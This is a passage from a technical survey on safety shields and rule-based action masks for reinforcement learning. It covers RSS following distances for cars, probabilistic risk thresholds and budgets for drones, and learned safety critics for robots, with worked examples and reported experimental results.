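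The rules also cover sideways distances. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that RSS treats two vehicles as dangerously close only if the gaps along the road and across it are both too small. A car can therefore drive right beside another in the next lane.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to check the proof for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. They also proved that the distance is minimal, meaning that any smaller gap leads to a collision in the worst case. The rule is therefore as permissive as its assumptions allow. They left the sideways rules for future work because a car can reverse its sideways motion without first stopping, which makes the proof harder.

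### Objections to the distance rule

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study supported by Intel, found that the formula misses some collisions. The formula compares where the cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes could hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts to brake at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives 10 + 25 − 50 = −15 metres, so it requires no gap. But the rear car gains half a metre before it starts to brake and another half-metre before the speeds are equal, so the cars need a gap of 1 metre.

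Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases. The original proof and the version that Strauss and Mitsch checked both assume that b_min is smaller than b_max, so neither proof is wrong. But an engineer who enters other values into the formula still gets an answer, which can be unsafe.

The braking rates are also uncertain. They depend on the tyres, brake wear, the slope and curve of the road, and the surface under each wheel. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap for two cars at 25 m/s. If the front car brakes at up to 1 g and the rear car at 0.6 g or more, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and may brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. If a rule always assumed ice, it would be safe, but the gaps it required would be too long to be practical in summer.

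One proposal is to divide the driving conditions into many small ranges and prove the rule for each one. The software would choose the range that fits the present conditions. This makes the rule more permissive, but the guarantee depends on the software choosing the right range, and the proof does not cover that choice.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. In their example, if it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car hits it at about 7 m/s. Raising b_max to 10 makes such a collision less likely but increases the required gap to 34.35 metres. With no limit on b_max, the rule treats every front car as stationary and requires a gap of 54.35 metres, which they say would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set these values because they determine what one driver may assume about another.

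Others object that the rules are too cautious. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) accepts that they can reduce comfort, progress and fuel economy, and suggests allowing the car to swerve as well as brake, which would permit smaller gaps. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which uses the distance rule to space out aircraft, warns that the rule guarantees nothing about traffic flow. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be sure of obeying the first rule if its sensors miss the vehicle ahead.

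### Legal safety

A car in the middle lane of a highway, surrounded by other cars, cannot prevent all of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that any highway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, so a car that had to rule out every collision could never drive on the road. They therefore require only that the car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

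Krasowski and colleagues call this weaker requirement legal safety, or passive safety. Under it, an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not count as a violation. For example, if two cars are driving slowly uphill and the front one rolls back into the other, the front car is responsible under RSS.

Legal safety makes proofs possible in traffic, where no proof can cover every conceivable driver. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, guarantee safety for unlimited time. Like the lane-change mask described earlier, their method assumes that other vehicles obey the traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light. If everyone followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no collisions, but a single car that follows it can still be in a fatal collision, even if it is not to blame.

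It also depends on an interpretation of the law. RSS formalises the "duty of care", the principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the duty's meaning changes over time and becomes clearer through court cases, so a court's judgement of an accident could differ from the formula's result.

### Rules that refer to the past

Some rules depend on earlier events, such as the rule that the hot-water tank's valve must keep each setting for three seconds. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues) gives every action a condition written in a temporal logic about the past, with operators for "at the previous step" and "since". The mask allows an action when its condition is true. The software can evaluate the condition from the present state and from which parts of the condition were true one step earlier,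 so it does not have to store the whole history.

They tested such a mask on a simulated boat that should sail clockwise laps. The boat earned a reward whenever it reached a checkpoint from the right direction, so the unmasked learner just moved back and forth over one checkpoint. The mask allowed each movement only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat could move west only if it had last passed the southern or eastern checkpoint. The masked learner sailed proper laps and reached the highest possible score.

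Varricchione and colleagues also proved that for every formal shield there is a mask of this kind that allows exactly the same actions, as long as the mask's conditions can refer to the same information as the shield. Such a mask also takes less computation to build, because the time needed to compute a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification.

However, the proof starts from a finished shield and translates its internal states into conditions on the past. An engineer without a shield has nothing to translate and must work out the conditions by hand. The paper's mask for the hot-water tank shows how easily this can go wrong. In words, its conditions are:

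- The valve may be open for the next second if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve is either open already or has been closed for three seconds.
- The valve may be closed for the next second if the level is at least 4 litres and the valve is either closed already or has been open for three seconds.

Suppose the controller opens the valve at 93 litres and the level is 94 litres a second later. The mask then blocks every action, because the rules forbid keeping the valve open above 93 litres and forbid closing it after only one second.

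In the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed, the limit of 93 litres applies only to opening a closed valve. A correct mask would let an open valve stay open until the three seconds are over, and then for as long as the level is at most 97 litres. Varricchione and colleagues assume in their proofs that some action is always available. They report no results for the tank because they expected the mask and the shield to produce the same policies.

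Similar mistakes occur in driving. Wang and Althoff list four systems that replace unsafe choices from a fixed list of actions, and find that none guarantees safety. One uses a constant safety gap, one assumes that other cars keep a constant speed, and one relies on predictions that may be wrong. The fourth uses RSS at intersections but assumes that braking is always safe there, although a car that brakes in the middle of a junction can end up in another car's path.

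Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) note in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that people can list the unsafe actions for each state in a small environment, but that this becomes impractical in a complex one.

### Checking that an action always remains

A computer could easily find the mistake in the tank's mask by testing whether at least one action is allowed for every combination of water level, valve position and time since the last change. Continuous quantities have too many values to test one by one, so they need a solver that can check whole ranges at once.

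In some tests by Kim and colleagues, the robot ran out of allowed actions. They use a solver to check, before the robot is switched on, whether for every observation and every relevant history some action satisfies all the rules. Logicians call a rule set with this property realizable. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules or the system.

Rules about the past can make the question undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it for every rule set. This can happen when rules on continuous quantities use an operator that returns a variable's previous value. Rules can apply this operator to its own results repeatedly, which requires unlimited memory, so the solver may run forever.

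Kim and colleagues proved that the question is decidable if the current values and the chosen action fully determine the next values that the rules refer to. The engineer can then rewrite a rule about where the robot was as a rule about where the action will take it. Kim and colleagues' rule against going round in circles qualifies because it divides the space into a finite number of regions, looks a fixed number of steps ahead and assumes that the robot moves predictably, which would not be true in random wind.

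Even when the general question is undecidable, engineers can often prove the property for a particular rule set, or write rules that make the answer obvious. Fulton and Platzer's rule, for example, always allows braking. In the single-lane version of RSS, each other vehicle sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so a car that keeps to the lowest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that this would no longer work if a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because it might then have to both accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

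### Searching for counterexamples

Testing can reveal errors in a rule set but cannot prove it correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the software would mean starting again. A targeted search can find errors with far fewer tests by concentrating on situations near the boundary of what the rules allow.

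Strauss and Mitsch tested a faulty controller by making the rear car accelerate as hard as the controller allowed. The car kept accelerating for one step too long and hit the car in front. A monitor derived from the proved rules raised an alarm at the moment of the mistake, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision. It also identified the broken condition. If a test of an unproved model ends in a collision without an alarm, the fault lies in the model's rules. Strauss and Mitsch chose these tests by hand and left automated search for future work.

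The search may need a different measure of danger from the one the rule uses. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic scenes for testing, replaces the RSS distance with one based on the vehicles' physical limits. The RSS distance is deliberately cautious, which suits a car on the road but makes it harder to identify scenes that are only just survivable.

Testing remains useful after a proof, because the proof assumes that the model is correct. Tests can show whether real cars behave as the equations predict and how the car drives with particular parameter values. Strauss and Mitsch simulated two cars that drive towards each other and then brake. The cars stopped much closer together when the formula used a response time of 1 second than when it used 6 seconds.

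### What standards require

A proof of the rules supplies only part of the evidence that safety standards require about the whole system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hardware failures and software bugs. It sets targets for hardware failure rates and requires a systematic development process in which engineers can trace each software requirement to a safety goal. For a rule set, that means showing that the software and hardware apply the rules correctly.

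A car can meet all these requirements and still crash because the rules themselves are bad. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the safety of the decisions "nominal safety", and in 2017 they knew of no standard for it. Koopman and colleagues describe a draft standard that came closer. It covered the "safety of the intended functionality" and became the full standard ISO 21448 in 2022. The draft divides scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Engineers have to shrink the known unsafe group and look for unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. They can use a proof to move a scenario into the known safe group if the model covers it, but not to find scenarios the model leaves out.

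## What can be promised when harm can only be made unlikely?

A formal shield or a proved rule can guarantee that a system never reaches an unsafe state, but only if the controller always has a way to avoid one. Once a model includes wind, faulty sensors or unpredictable road users, there may be no such way, and engineers can then promise only that harm is unlikely. The simplest method is to limit the risk of each action, but the risks of many allowed actions can add up until harm is nearly certain.

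### When the worst case blocks everything

In the earlier grid example, the wind could only push the drone northeast, and the algorithm still ruled out six cells. Suppose instead that a gust can override any command and push the drone one cell in any direction. If the algorithm treats the wind as an opponent, it rules out the cells next to the building, then the cells next to those, and so on until it has ruled out the whole map and no shield exists, because no action is allowed anywhere.

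This result does not account for how unlikely the worst case is. If gusts occur at 5 percent of steps, the chance that five in a row push the drone into a building five cells away is at most 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Similarly, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a model in which sensors fail with some probability, because a model without sensor faults is too optimistic and one in which the sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

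### A limit on the risk of each action

A threshold shield allows an action if the system could still keep the probability of harm within the next h steps at or below a limit ε. Let mₖ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and m₀(s) is 0 for every other state. The risk of action a is the average over its possible outcomes,

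qₖ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · mₖ₋₁(s′),

and mₖ(s) is the lowest of these risks over all actions. The shield allows a if qₕ(s, a) ≤ ε.

Suppose that the wind in the original grid pushes the drone northeast with a probability of 5 percent, and that there are no other buildings. The six cells that the absolute shield ruled out then have these risks:

| Cell | Risk of flying north | Risk of flying east |
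|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 3A | 0.7% | 14% |
| 3B | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 4A | 14.3% | 100% |
| 4B | 9.75% | 100% |
| 4C | 5% | 100% |

With a threshold of 1 percent, the drone may use 2A, 3A and 3B. But if it flies north from 3A, the wind has a 5 percent chance of carrying it to 4B. Even the safest action there has a risk of 9.75 percent, so the shield allows no action.

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Its shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no more than the lowest risk, where δ is between 0 and 1. The safest action is therefore always allowed, and with δ = 0.5, the shield also allows actions up to twice as risky. In a two-player Snake game, the shielded learner never lost through a collision and won about 96 percent of its games, compared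 with 54 percent for the unshielded learner.

A relative threshold allows the least risk where the system is safest. With δ = 0.5, it would allow a risk of up to 19.5 percent in cell 4B but forbid a risk of 0.7 percent in cell 2A. It allows no risk where the lowest risk is zero.

The horizon h is limited because a small risk at every step makes harm almost certain in the long run, whatever the controller does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs.

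### What a drone in the wind gained from some risk

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested threshold shields on the delivery drone described earlier, which flies in random wind. Each cell of the drone's map had its own wind direction. The shields used a 20-step lookahead and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

With the threshold of 0, the drone took the long, less rewarding detour around the buildings mentioned earlier. With either of the other two thresholds, it learned to fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. But the drones allowed some risk learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the drone allowed no risk, and they earned more reward than the unshielded drone.

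According to the article, these two shields removed the most dangerous routes from the search but left most of the useful ones. A threshold of 0 also removed the good route between the buildings. This evidence comes from one small map. The thresholds applied to each decision, so the results do not show that the risk over a whole flight was at most 3 or 5 percent.

### How small risks add up

If a controller takes a 1 percent risk of harm 100 times, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. After 500 times it is more than 99 percent. A car that makes two decisions a second makes 7,200 in an hour, so even a risk of 0.01 percent per decision would give a 51 percent chance of harm within the hour. A threshold allows a controller to take less than the full risk each time, but a controller trained for reward will often take all of it if riskier actions bring more reward.

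An example based on one by Heck and colleagues shows why the shield does not prevent this. A drone has to pass three hazards. At each of the first two, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10 percent risk of crashing. The third has a 10 percent risk whatever the drone does. The total risk is 10 percent without shortcuts, 19 percent with one and 27.1 percent with both.

Suppose the operator accepts a total risk of 20 percent and sets the shield's threshold to that figure. At the first hazard, the shield allows the shortcut because the drone could still keep the total at 19 percent by taking the detour at the second. At the second hazard, the shield allows the shortcut again because the risk from that point on is also 19 percent. The drone can therefore take both shortcuts and exceed the limit. Each calculation assumes that the drone will act as safely as possible afterwards, but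 the shield does not make it do so.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses three ways to handle such cases:

- The shield can allow the risky action every time, as a threshold shield does.
- It can allow the action only if the controller has not already used up the permitted risk.
- It can never allow the action.

The article chooses the first option and acknowledges that the controller may then break the overall limit. It argues that the second option is hard to compute and restricts a controller because of past risks that did no harm. The third option can block every action, even when safe policies exist.

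Whether past risks should count depends on what the operator has promised. A drone that has survived its first shortcut is in no more danger than one that took the detour, so past risks are irrelevant to a promise about the next 20 steps. They do count toward a promise about the whole flight, because some drones that take the first shortcut never reach the second.

Threshold shields still leave some risk. Pranger and Könighofer tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in their grid world with slippery tiles and lava. With both shields, the learner earned a high reward early in training, but a small number of falls still occurred. Some probabilistic shields also look only a short way ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) address this by judging a whole sequence of actions at once, which made training considerably safer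 in simulated navigation tasks.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would keep the total risk within the limit for every controller and never interfere with a controller that already meets the limit. A shield can do both when the limit is zero, but Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100 percent, there are systems for which no shield can do both.

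Their proof uses a system that moves left or right with equal probability. On either side, the controller can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. The limit on total risk is 50 percent. Consider three controllers:

- Controller A chooses harm only on the left, so its total risk is 50 percent, which is within the limit.
- Controller B chooses harm only on the right, so it is also within the limit.
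- Controller C chooses harm on both sides, so its total risk is 100 percent.

Suppose the system moves left and the controller chooses harm. The shield cannot distinguish controller A from controller C, because both have done the same thing so far. Blocking the action would interfere with A, which is safe, so the shield has to allow it. By the same reasoning, it has to allow harm on the right to avoid interfering with B. As a result, it never stops C, and the total risk is 100 percent.

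The total risk depends on what the controller would do on both sides, but a shield observes only the side that the system reaches. This does not matter when the limit is zero, because any action that could lead to harm breaks the limit whatever happens elsewhere. The theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the current choice. Software that could analyse the controller's complete policy could compute its total risk, but would have to repeat the analysis whenever training changed the policy.

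### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues designed three kinds of shield that each give up part of the ideal. The **optimistic shield** works on the assumption that the controller acts as safely as possible on every path the system did not take. It adds up the extra risk of the choices so far,

Σ Pr(path to step k) · (q(sₖ, aₖ) − m(sₖ)),

where q is the risk of the chosen action and m the lowest achievable risk, both without a time limit. Each term is weighted by the probability of reaching that step. The shield allows an action as long as the sum is no more than the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start.

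For the drone with three hazards, this allowance is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10 to 19 percent, using 9 points. The second would use another 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 points, but only 1 remains, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 19 percent.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe controller, but it does not always keep the total risk within the limit. In the left-or-right example, the harmful action on the left uses 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, which is exactly the allowance. The same is true on the right, so the shield allows the harmful action on both sides.

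The **pessimistic shield** assumes the opposite, that the controller takes the most dangerous actions possible on every other path. It allows a risky action only after the controller has made enough safe choices to keep the total within the limit even in that worst case. At the three hazards, it forces the drone to take the first detour but allows the second shortcut. It always meets the limit, but it can block a controller that would have been safe.

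A **saturated shield** also always meets the limit, but it would break the limit if it allowed even one more policy. In the left-or-right example, one such shield allows harm on the left and forbids it on the right.

| Shield | Harmful action on the left | Harmful action on the right | Highest possible total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 100% |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0% |
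| Saturated (one of many) | allowed | blocked | 50% |

The choice of saturated shield determines which safe controllers it interferes with. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm to compute one, so they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a record of the controller's choices and permit each one if the highest possible total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a less useful choice early in the record can use up the allowed risk before a better one comes up.

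The software can also add choices while the system is in use, but only between runs. If it updated the shield in the middle of a run, it could permit harm on the left when the system moves left and harm on the right when it moves right, even though each permission would look safe on its own.

### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four environments: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone delivery maps, and a power-management problem. In each, they used one controller that pursued reward without regard to safety, one trained to be cautious, and one that acted at random. They tested each controller with three risk limits, for a total of 36 combinations.

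They compared their shields with an absolute shield and with a threshold shield that limits how much each action can add to the lowest achievable risk. The threshold shield exceeded the overall limit in 12 of the 36 combinations and blocked as much as the absolute shield in several others. The table gives results for the controller that pursued only reward. In the last three columns, the first figure is the total risk and the second is the share of choices the shield allowed.

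| Task and limit | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Threshold shield | Shield built from recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79.2% |
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2.0% | 0%, 2.0% | 10.0%, 20.2% |
| Smaller drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| Larger drone map, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 20.0%, 74.3% |

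On the larger drone map, the threshold shield was more permissive and still met the limit, though its design did not guarantee this. On that map, the optimistic shield let the same controller reach a risk of 58.6 percent. The pessimistic shield blocked about as much as the absolute shield in every test, so its weaker requirement had almost no practical benefit.

Heck and colleagues built the shields in the last column from a million recorded steps, although in most cases 40,000 were enough to come close to the final result. The shields that added choices between runs were only slightly less permissive, and even the slowest answered about 700 queries a second. All these guarantees assume that the model's probabilities are exact.

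### Giving the learner a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a different method, in which the learner has to say in advance where it will take risks. They add a number b to the state, the risk budget, which is the highest probability of harm still allowed from that point on. When the learner chooses an action, it also chooses a budget b(s′) for each possible next state. The shield requires

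Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s′) ≤ b,

and no budget may be lower than the lowest achievable risk in its state. An unsafe state therefore needs a budget of 1.

The drone approaches the three hazards with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it must assign a budget of 1 to the crash, which has a probability of 0.1. That leaves (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.11 if it survives. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield forbids it. If the drone takes the first detour instead, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and may take the second shortcut.

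On average, the budget cannot rise from one step to the next. The budget is 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the starting budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds throughout training and use. They also proved that the best policy behind the shield achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly.

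This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the learner gives the shield information about the other path that the shield otherwise lacks. In the left-or-right example, the learner has to declare how it divides its budget before the system moves. Controller A would assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, controller B would do the opposite, and controller C could not assign 1 to both.

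In tests on small grid worlds, a data buffer and a version of Pacman, the shielded learner stayed within its risk limit throughout training and earned more reward than two methods that limit average cost through training alone. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded learner in most tasks, but much more slowly when it had to cross a bridge over lava with at most a 1 percent risk, while the unshielded learner took the short, dangerous route.

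Later work extends the budget to systems whose probabilities are unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the worst probabilities within an estimated range. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### What written rules can and cannot limit

Fixed rules that depend only on the current state cannot account for risk already taken. The drone reaches the second hazard in the same position whether it took the first shortcut or the first detour, so the rules must allow the same actions in both cases. To keep the total risk at or below 20 percent, they must always forbid one of the two shortcuts, even when the drone has not taken the other.

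Heck and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction by building shields without memory, which work like such a table. In the corridor with a limit of 10 percent, the shield without memory allowed 2 percent of the reward-seeking controller's choices, compared with 20.2 percent for the shield with memory. On the smaller drone map with a limit of 20 percent, the figures were 23.9 and 65.6 percent. In power management, however, the shield without memory was often the more permissive one, because a single recorded choice determined what it allowed in that state, regardless of what had happened before.

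An engineer who wants a fixed table can still limit the total risk if the number of decisions is known. If each of n actions adds at most ε to the lowest achievable risk, the total risk is at most nε above the lowest achievable at the start. For example, to limit the total increase to 1 percentage point over 100 decisions, the table can allow each action to add at most 0.01 percentage points. This limit is safe but strict, because it divides the allowed risk among 100 actions even if the controller needs to take only one risky action.

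A less strict rule keeps a running total, as the hot-water tank's rules keep a timer for the valve. The software starts with an allowance, subtracts the extra risk of each action and forbids any action that would use more than remains. The total extra risk therefore cannot exceed the allowance on any path, so it cannot exceed it on average. With an allowance of 10 points, the drone could take either shortcut but not both. In the left-or-right example, the rule would block harm on both sides, because it subtracts the full 100 points instead of weighting them by the probability of going left or right. An engineer can write such a rule in a few lines, but it needs a sound estimate of the extra risk of every action.

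## How does a learned shield judge an action, and what can it promise?

A learned shield estimates from data how likely an action is to lead to failure, and blocks or changes the action if the estimate is too high. Engineers use one when nobody can write a good model or rule for the hazard. For example, a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets can spill them in ways that no simple formula describes. A neural network's estimate usually has no guarantee, though an estimate based on carefully counted outcomes can have a statistical one. Some designs place a fixed check around the learned estimate, and any guarantee then comes from the check.

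### The safety critic

Most learned shields contain a safety critic, usually a neural network, that estimates the probability of a future failure given a state and an action. The threshold shields described earlier calculate the same probability from a known model.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, estimate it with an update after every step. Suppose action a has taken the system from state s to state s′. The target for the estimate Q(s, a) is

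y = 1 if s′ is unsafe, and otherwise Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that a cautious backup policy would choose in s′. The estimate then moves part of the way towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (y − Q(s, a)),

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The method looks a fixed number of steps ahead and keeps a separate estimate for each number of steps remaining. The shield allows the action if the estimate for the full horizon is no more than a threshold ε.

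In the earlier grid example, flying north from cell 4A has a 14.3 percent risk of ending in the building. Suppose the critic's estimate is 20 percent and α is 0.1. The drone usually arrives in 4B, where the lowest risk is 9.75 percent, and the estimate falls to about 19 percent. One time in 20, the wind pushes the drone into the building, and the estimate instead rises to 28 percent. The average target is 0.95 × 0.0975 + 0.05 × 1, or 14.3 percent, so the estimate settles around the right value even though the critic is never given the probability of wind.

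Goodall and Belardinelli prove that such estimates converge if the software stores each one separately in a table, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate and a few other conditions hold. Convergence does not limit how wrong the estimates can be at any given time. The proof does not apply to neural networks, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### Recovery policies

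The risk of an action depends on which controller acts afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli estimate the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following a recovery policy, a learned fallback controller trained only to avoid failure. They contrast this with Recovery RL, an earlier method whose critic estimates the risk when the task controller keeps acting and the recovery policy steps in occasionally.

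How many actions the shield allows depends on which controller its risk estimate assumes will act next. Suppose the car from the stopping-distance example is driving at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the obstacle. If it coasts for half a second, it has 50 metres left and needs 40 to stop, so a recovery policy that brakes fully can still prevent the collision. If the estimate instead assumes that a half-trained task controller keeps driving, coasting can look dangerous and the shield may block it unnecessarily.

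Goodall and Belardinelli also prove that the total risk is at most ε, whatever the task controller proposes, if the recovery policy is safe enough from every starting state, the thresholds for all steps add up to no more than ε, and the shield checks each threshold correctly. The third condition is the difficult one to meet, because a critic that underestimates an action's risk lets the action through.

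The method records a value of zero for each rejected action, so that the task controller stops proposing it. In tests on grid worlds, control tasks and a version of Pacman, with ten random seeds, the method reached the intended safety probability in almost every case. Most exceptions occurred in the larger state spaces, where the learner had less data for each state.

### A critic for a walking robot

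In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall. They labelled each recorded moment by whether the robot fell within a fixed number of time steps, since a stumble may cause a fall several time steps later.

Five networks make the prediction separately, and the software averages the most pessimistic 40 percent of their predictions. The filter then limits how fast the resulting safety score may fall, much like a control barrier function. A score of 0.9 may fall no lower than 0.7 at the next step, and a score of 0.5 may not fall at all. When a proposed command would break this limit, the filter shifts it in the direction that raises the score fastest, just far enough to meet the limit. The filter relaxes the limit slightly when the networks'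 predictions disagree.

The critic learned on flat ground, with random variations in the robot's physics. The tests added uneven ground, random errors in the commands and sudden pushes. The filtered robot succeeded more often than both an unfiltered robot and one with a learned barrier function that looked only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious.

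Ju and colleagues also tested what happens when the filter relies on a wrong model. They compared a version that used the standard simulator to predict the next state and scored that prediction with a version that scored the state and action directly. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the simulator's predictions were at times badly wrong. In one run, the score of the predicted state dropped to about 0.5 while the score of the state the robot reached stayed near 1, so the filter changed commands unnecessarily. The direct version handled pushes better, but the simulator version did better when command errors were large and frequent.

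The following table compares the direct version with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, in the push tests. The simulation ran at 50 steps a second.

| | Ju and colleagues, flat | SafeFall, flat | Ju and colleagues, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
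| Average warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The longer warning gives the filter about 0.6 seconds to act on flat ground instead of 0.24, but the share of missed failures more than doubled on the uneven ground that the critic had not trained on. The absolute error rates are also doubtful. On flat ground, they imply an accuracy well above 80 percent, but the paper reports 62 percent for both predictors. The table is therefore more useful for comparing the predictors than for judging how often either would fail.

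### Barrier functions learned from images

A shield that relies on camera images has to estimate how close an action would bring the system to an unsafe state, because the images don't contain that distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets using two cameras. People labelled recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled". A learned world model compressed each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicted how actions would change it. A safety critic then estimated how close each action would bring the arm to a spill.

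A network trained to recognise failure from yes-or-no labels tends to give nearly the same score to all safe states, with a sudden drop at the boundary with failure. A filter needs the score to change gradually so that it can tell a slightly risky action from a safe one. Nakamura and colleagues therefore added a training penalty, which needed no extra labels, to keep the score from changing too steeply between safe and failed examples.

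They tested the arm with a controller trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran each method 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Method | Spilled | Safe but did not lift the bag | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the recovery policy when risk is high | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Learned barrier function without the smoothness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
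| Learned barrier function with the penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the smooth one also helped the arm finish the task. It made small corrections that steered the arm to a better grip, whereas switching to the recovery policy left the arm stuck. From 60 trials without a spill, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that spills occur in fewer than about 5 percent of similar trials. Nakamura and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee, because the latent states, the predictions and the critic are all learned approximations.

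### Learning around written rules

Some learned shields keep a written rule and learn only the part that people cannot easily write. In their option-shielding method, Ascari and colleagues begin with a rule for a simulated city: a move is unsafe if the next cell contains a pedestrian or belongs to a military zone. The rule looks one cell ahead. The controller chooses among longer manoeuvres called options, such as "drive north to the next intersection", and a critic learns how likely the whole manoeuvre is to obey the rule. Its target after each move is

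y = p · (β + (1 − β) · Q(s′, o)),

where p is the probability that the move was safe according to the rule, β is the probability that option o ends in the new state s′, and Q is here the estimated probability that the rest of the option is safe. If the move was 90 percent safe, the option continues and the rest is 80 percent safe, the target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent.

The shield multiplies the controller's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two options are equally likely and have safety estimates of 10 and 90 percent, the shield makes the risky one 10 percent likely. But a controller that prefers the risky option by 99 to 1 would still choose it about 92 percent of the time. The shield has no threshold, so it reduces risk without capping it. In the experiments, a violation ended the episode without a reward, which discouraged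 the controller from preferring risky options.

On a large map, the safe route required a long detour around the military zone and, during school hours, the pedestrians. Over ten random seeds, a controller whose shield learned alongside it committed 87 percent fewer cumulative violations than the same controller without a safety mechanism, and 83 percent fewer than one trained to limit expected violations. With a shield trained beforehand, the controller committed almost none, not counting any violations made while collecting the shield's training data. With the original shield, which judged single moves, the controller also committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

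On a smaller map, the car had a 30 percent chance at each step of repeating its previous move, which imitated inertia. Both kinds of shield led to a nearly optimal route. Compared with the shield that judged single moves, the shields that judged whole options had 75 percent fewer violations if they learned during training and 98 percent fewer if they were trained beforehand. This supports the earlier point that rules covering only the next step are inadequate for systems with inertia. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so the experiments do not test how errors in either would affect the method.

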